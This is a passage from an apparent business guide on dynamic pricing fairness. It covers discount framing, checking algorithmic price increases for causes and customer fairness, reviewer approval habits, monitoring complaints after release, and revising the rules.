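A seller whose demand peaks at regular times can also treat the highest price as the normal one and offer discounts the rest of the time. Zhang recommends this and calls it "dynamic discounting". In his example, a Wendy's burger costs $6 from 11 a.m. to noon, $8 from noon to 1 p.m. and $7 from 1 p.m. to 3 p.m. Wendy's could instead advertise an $8 burger with $2 off before noon and $1 off after 1 p.m. The prices would be the same, but Zhang expects customers to like the second version much better because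 nearly everyone gets a discount.

Whether they deserve to like it better depends on what they paid before. Suppose the burger used to cost $7 all day, and that of every 100 customers, 20 come before noon, 50 between noon and 1 p.m. and 30 later. The average price under the new scheme is

0.2 × $6 + 0.5 × $8 + 0.3 × $7 = $7.30

Half the customers now pay a dollar more, and the average price has risen by 30 cents. Describing this only as a discount scheme would disguise the increase. But if 20 of the lunchtime customers learn about the lower price and start coming before noon, the average falls to $6.90, and those who still come at peak time have a shorter queue.

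A discount gives customers useful information when they hear about it early enough to change their plans. If Wendy's put the prices in its app the day before, a student with a free hour at 11 could plan to eat then and save $2. If the discount appears only on a board at the counter, it mostly goes to people who would have bought at that time anyway.

Some customers must also pay the full price. In this example half of them do, so $8 is a real price. Zhang suggests that Coca-Cola could have made its hot-weather price the regular price and offered discounts when it was cooler. But if that price were $1 and a can cost 75 cents on nine days out of ten, hardly anyone would pay it, and customers would be right to think of the $1 as including a surcharge.

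The worst version advertises a discount from a full price that nobody pays. Consumer Reports accused Uber and Lyft of this. It first put the share of fake discounts on their apps at nearly 11% and now puts it at 12.4%. Both companies deny the accusation.

A seller can avoid most of these problems by discounting from the old price. If it cannot afford that, it has to raise the peak price, and it should announce the increase and the discount together.

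## Checking a price before release and watching it afterwards

A shop that changes a dozen prices a year can think about each one. A chain whose software proposes 1,000 increases in a summer needs a routine that lets most of them through and stops the few that would offend customers. Gizem Yalcin Williams and 12 co-authors surveyed pricing managers and interviewed five pricing experts. Their advice was to set limits on the software, make its workings visible and keep people involved, according to Texas McCombs' *Dynamic Pricing Can Optimize Profits but Alienate Customers*. A seller can turn that into five steps:

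1. Find out what caused the increase: cost, demand or data about the customer.
2. Compare the cause with the rules from the 1986 surveys.
3. Forecast the share of customers who would call the price unfair.
4. Write down the true reason as customers would read it.
5. Pass the price, block it or refer it to a person.

Suppose the software proposes raising the price of a fan from $30 to $39 on the first day of a heatwave.

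### Finding the cause

An optimiser produces a price without giving a reason. To find the reason, the shop can rerun it with one input set back to its ordinary value and see whether the price changes. This works because, as Huang and Hooker (2026) point out in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, pricing algorithms usually return the same price for the same inputs. They advise auditors to request all the prices within a short time, in case someone updates the software in between, and to store each price with its inputs, the time and the software version. If the software also runs random price tests, the shop has to switch them off first.

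Suppose the optimiser assumes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises. The most profitable price is then

p = (A + c) / 2

where c is what the shop paid for a fan and A is the price at which nobody would buy one. On an ordinary day A is $42 and c is $18, so the price is $30. The heat raises A to $59, and the shop paid $19 for the fans now on its shelves, so the price becomes $39.

| Input | Ordinary day | Heatwave | Price if only this input returns to its ordinary value |
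|---|---|---|---|
| What the shop paid for a fan | $18 | $19 | $38.50 |
| Forecast temperature | 22°C | 34°C | $30.50 |
| Fans in stock | 80 | 70 | $39 |
| Customer's past purchases | Left out | Included | $39 |

Heat accounts for $8.50 of the increase and cost for 50 cents, while stock and customer data have no effect. Under dual entitlement, the shop may pass on the full $1 rise in its cost, so the highest fair price is $31. The other $8 would come from customers' greater need for a fan.

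### Reaching a verdict

The shop can make the forecast with a language model it has already tested against real customers. If the model's share is 90%, the correction from the earlier flashlight example lowers it to 64% (0.8 × 90 − 8).

The verdict on a price should allow for error in the forecast. Huang and Hooker designed an audit to test whether insurers and lenders charge some groups more than others. A firm passes only if the whole range of plausible values for the difference lies within the permitted limit, and fails only if the whole range lies outside it. Anything else counts as "insufficient information", and the auditor collects more data or refers the case upwards. A firm therefore cannot pass just because the sample was too small to reveal a problem.

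The shop can do the same with its earlier cut-offs of 35% and 55%. If it allows for an error of six points either way, it gets these rules:

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Pass | The price is within the highest fair price, customer data did not raise it, and the forecast is below 29% |
| Block | The forecast is above 61% |
| Refer | Everything else, including any increase whose cause the shop cannot find |

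The shop blocks the $39 price for the fan because its forecast is 64%. A $31 price would pass with a forecast of 20%. Blocking and referring both leave the old price in place, but only a senior manager can overrule a block. That manager can then consider rationing, a smaller increase or another response to the shortage.

The shop should set the rules for its fairness check before it sees any price proposals. It also needs a separate legal check, since a price that passes the fairness check could still break a price-gouging law or a ban on personalised pricing.

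### The publicity test

A price passes the publicity test if the seller could state the true reason for it in public and still charge it. The shop should take that reason from the causes it has just identified, because a marketing department might substitute a more flattering one. If the fan is priced at $31, an honest label could say, "This fan cost us $1 more than usual." At $39, the label would also have to say, "We added another $8 because it is hot."

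Andreas Leibbrandt's experiment in *Behavioral Constraints on Pricing* offers some support for the test. It involved 645 people, who first bid for ten real goods. Each seller then learned what two customers had bid and offered each of them a price. When the bids differed, the sellers charged the two customers different prices this often:

| What customers could see | What sellers thought customers could see | Different prices |
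|---|---|---|
| Their own price | Their own price | 77% |
| Both prices and the other customer's bid | Their own price | 74% |
| Both prices | Both prices | 34% |

Sellers were more restrained in their pricing when they expected customers to compare prices, since customers were less likely to buy if someone else was paying less. When a price was below a customer's own bid, customers accepted 54% of offers if another customer paid the same price and 41% if that customer paid less. In 2000, Amazon stopped charging customers different prices for the same DVDs after customers complained in online forums.

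Some sellers charged equal prices even in private, but sellers did so less often when more money was at stake. When the two bids were less than a dollar apart, sellers charged different prices only 44% of the time. A company should therefore not rely on its managers' consciences to prevent unfair price increases when they would be most profitable.

The experiment made prices public, but not the reasons for them. Making prices public did not lower them for everyone. The share of lower bidders who faced a price at least $1 above their bid rose from 36% to 64%, because sellers offered them the price meant for the other customer.

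The publicity test is weaker for a heatwave price because the price is already on the shelf. FIFA published its World Cup prices and charged them anyway, and Coca-Cola's Ivester told a magazine that hot-weather pricing was fair. A manager who believes a price is fair will think it passes the test. The shop should therefore show a few customers, or at least someone outside the pricing team, a label that gives the real reason for the price.

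If the test fails because two customers would pay different amounts, the shop could narrow the gap instead of removing it. In an experiment in *Price Discrimination and Fairness Concerns*, by Englmaier, Gratz and Reisinger, resentment among customers who paid more grew faster than goodwill among those who paid less, so the most profitable gap was smaller than standard theory predicts.

### How many violations get through

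Suppose 50 of the 1,000 proposed increases would break the norm. The check catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950. Counting blocked and referred prices together, it sends this many to review:

0.8 × 50 + 0.1 × 950 = 40 + 95 = 135

Only 40 of the 135 proposals the check flags, or 30%, are real violations, although it classifies almost 90% of all proposals correctly. It also misses ten violations. The seller can move the cut-offs to catch more violations, but would then have to review more prices that are fair.

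| Violations caught | Fair prices wrongly flagged | Sent to review | Real violations among them | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 49 | 30 | 20 |
| 80% | 10% | 135 | 40 | 10 |
| 90% | 20% | 235 | 45 | 5 |

Going from the second row to the third takes 100 more reviews and catches five more violations, or 20 extra reviews for each. If a review costs $5, the extra reviews are worthwhile when an unfair increase would cost the shop more than $100, ignoring the profit it loses by delaying fair increases.

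A real shop does not know how many violations its check has missed. Rechecking 100 of the 865 prices that passed would find only about one violation. A better test is to run the check on invented proposals that customers have already called unfair in a survey, and count how many it flags. These proposals are set up so that they cannot be released.

### A cause that hides behind another input

Changing one input at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose the fan software also receives the number of people searching for fans on the shop's website, and responds to whichever signal of demand is stronger. If the shop resets only the temperature, to 22°C, or only the number of searches, the other input keeps the price at $39. The price falls to $30.50 only when the shop resets both, so someone who tested each input separately would wrongly conclude that demand had not raised the price.

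*A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection* (2024) describes this problem in software that looks for attacks on computer networks. If researchers scramble one of two closely related inputs, the model still gets the information from the other, so both can look unimportant. Many standard methods of explaining models share this weakness. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) notes that SHAP, one of the most popular, assumes that inputs are independent, and recommends checking for correlations first. If the shop finds any, it can change the related inputs as a group.

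The shop can also add up the effects of the separate changes. In the earlier table, they came to the full $9. With the website searches included, they come to only 50 cents. Some gap is normal, because inputs can strengthen each other's effects, but the shop should refer any proposal with a gap this large.

Another method searches for the change in inputs that would have led to a different decision. *Explainable Data-Driven Optimization* (2023) tested two versions after adding two irrelevant inputs. One version mostly left those inputs unchanged, while the other changed all the inputs about equally. A seller should therefore test a method on cases with known causes before relying on it.

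Data about customers can be hidden in the same way. Suppose a chain's app charges people with new phones $2 more for a fan, and the chain suspects that the phone is standing in for income. Huang and Hooker test for this by comparing two statistical models of the prices. The first estimates the phone's effect after allowing for legitimate factors such as delivery costs. The second also includes the average income of the customer's neighbourhood. If the phone's effect drops from $2 to 50 cents, most of it was an effect of income. Huang and Hooker flag an input if its effect changes by more than 10% and chance is unlikely to explain the change.

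Huang and Hooker tried this on the prices of 34 car insurers in Illinois, looking for inputs that stood in for the racial make-up of an area. The usual formula flagged none of them, because it treats the two models as independent although both use the same prices, and so exaggerates the uncertainty. With a corrected formula, the change was statistically significant for all 34 insurers and above 10% for 16. The data described areas rather than individual drivers, so they offer the results as an illustration and not as a judgment on the companies.

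A seller can avoid some of this investigation by choosing software that is easier to explain. *Learning to Price* (Sethuraman and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) presents a pricing program that adds up a separate amount for each feature of a product. In tests, the program learned prices close to the most profitable ones, so a seller may not have to give up much profit for a clear explanation. The program would still need to include a separate amount for heat.

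### Small steps and a rising reference price

If the check blocks a jump from $30 to $39, the software could still reach $39 by adding $1 a day for nine days. Each increase is about 3%, so a check that compares each price only with the previous day's might allow them all. The shop should compare each proposed price with the price before the first increase and limit the total increase over a week or a month.

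Landlords have used limits like this with RealPage's software, which recommends rents and can apply some of them automatically. Greystar, a large landlord, had daily and weekly limits on automatic acceptance, according to the government's complaint against RealPage in the Federal Register (2025). The complaint is about collusion between landlords, not fairness to tenants, but a shop can use the same kind of limit.

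The reference price can also creep up over several years. Suppose the fan's price rises by 10% in each heatwave and never comes back down. It goes from $30 to $33, then $36.30, and reaches $39.93 by the third summer, although each check measured an increase of only 10%.

To prevent this, the shop can store the reference price where the optimiser cannot change it, and raise it only when costs rise. However, customers get used to new prices, so a reference price from ten years ago would be too strict. The shop could keep it up to date by asking some customers each spring what they expect a fan to cost.

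### Reviewers who approve everything

A check that sends 135 proposals to review achieves little if the reviewers approve them all, and evidence from computer programming suggests that they might. When users of Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software, review its commands one at a time, they approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one harmless request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

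Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check, and the testers were not working on their own projects. People who review prices may be more careful. But if they caught the same 13.6% of the 40 violations that reached them, they would stop about five. The other 35 or so would go live along with the ten that the check missed, for a total of about 45 of the original 50.

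Users of the same tool rejected 39% of whole plans. A chain might therefore get more careful decisions by asking a reviewer about one plan to raise the prices of 40 summer products than by asking about each price separately. The chain can also send fewer cases to people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports Microsoft's argument that people should review only actions with a large impact or an uncertain outcome.

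*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving reviewers between tasks, flagging careless approvals, re-examining old decisions and removing incentives to approve by default. For a shop, removing those incentives means that a reviewer's bonus should not depend on revenue. Reviewers may also feel that rejecting a price is risky. Hospitality Net's opinion piece *The hotel still owns its price. It just stopped setting it* argues that hotel managers rarely overrule their software because they would have to explain any mistake. A shop can reverse this burden by requiring a written reason for approving a flagged price but not for rejecting one.

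Too many proposals can also lead managers to do nothing. The University of Salzburg's *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers* describes a study of hotels in which managers struggled to adjust room prices because the software gave them so many recommendations. In a study of seven clearance sales at the fashion chain Zara, managers could accept or overrule the software's prices, and those with too many prices to check tended to ignore the software, according to the Spanish business school IESE (2023).

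A shop therefore needs to decide what happens to a proposed price that nobody reviews. The Justice Department alleges that RealPage used automatic acceptance to keep landlords on its recommended rents. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the settlement requires that feature to work within limits the user sets. A shop should go further with prices its check has flagged, and keep the old price until somebody approves the new one.

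### What to watch after release

Suppose the shop releases the fan at $31. It should count complaints that mention fairness, with words such as "rip-off", "gouging" or "my neighbour paid less", separately from complaints that the fan is simply expensive. If it normally gets two fairness complaints per 1,000 fans sold, it would get six or more by chance in only about one of every 60 batches of 1,000 sales, so six is a reasonable point at which to review the price. Weekly counts would be misleading because a heatwave might triple both sales and complaints.

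A heatwave may last only a few days, so someone should read the complaints daily, including those about staff, since ride-hailing customers punished drivers for surge prices. A low number of complaints does not prove that customers accept a price, because they may not have noticed it, as with Instacart's tests. A seller that charges customers different prices can have staff look up the same item at the same moment from different accounts, as volunteers for Consumer Reports did with ride-hailing fares.

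Repeat purchases take longer to measure. A large chain can compare regular customers who bought the fan with similar customers of shops that kept the price at $30, and follow everything they buy for at least a year. A single shop will have to rely on complaints and conversations.

A single question from a journalist should start a review the same day. Whoever replies needs the recorded cause of the increase, so the company does not give an explanation it later has to correct, as Wendy's did.

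### Who may reverse a price

Lowering a price should be easier than raising it. Any store manager should be able to restore the $30 price without waiting for the head office or the next software update. Raising it again should require approval from a second person who does not earn a bonus from fan sales. The software must also not override the manager's decision for a set period, or it may raise the price again immediately.

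The shop should decide in advance when it will give refunds. If a manager overruled the block and 50 people paid $39 before the shop changed its mind, refunding each of them the $8 above $31 would cost $400.

### Correcting the rules

The shop should record each proposal's cause, forecast and verdict alongside what happened afterwards. Suppose it surveys 100 people who bought the fan at $31, and 31 of them call the price unfair. The margin of error is about nine points, so the true share is probably between 22% and 40%, above the forecast of 20%. If forecasts for other cost increases during the heatwave are also too low, the shop needs a new correction for such cases. Customers may not believe that costs rose just as the weather turned hot, in which case a clearer label could also help.

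Sales and complaints can't show whether customers would have accepted a price that the check blocked. If the rules are too strict, the shop could therefore go on rejecting acceptable increases for years. To avoid this, it can survey customers about a random sample of blocked prices, at little cost and without charging anyone more.

The shop should wait until the season ends to change the rules, so that nobody can move a cut-off to approve the $39 fan. Before adopting new rules, it can run last summer's 1,000 proposals through them and review every verdict that changes. It should also repeat the tests with invented violations whenever it updates the optimiser, since a new version may respond to different inputs.
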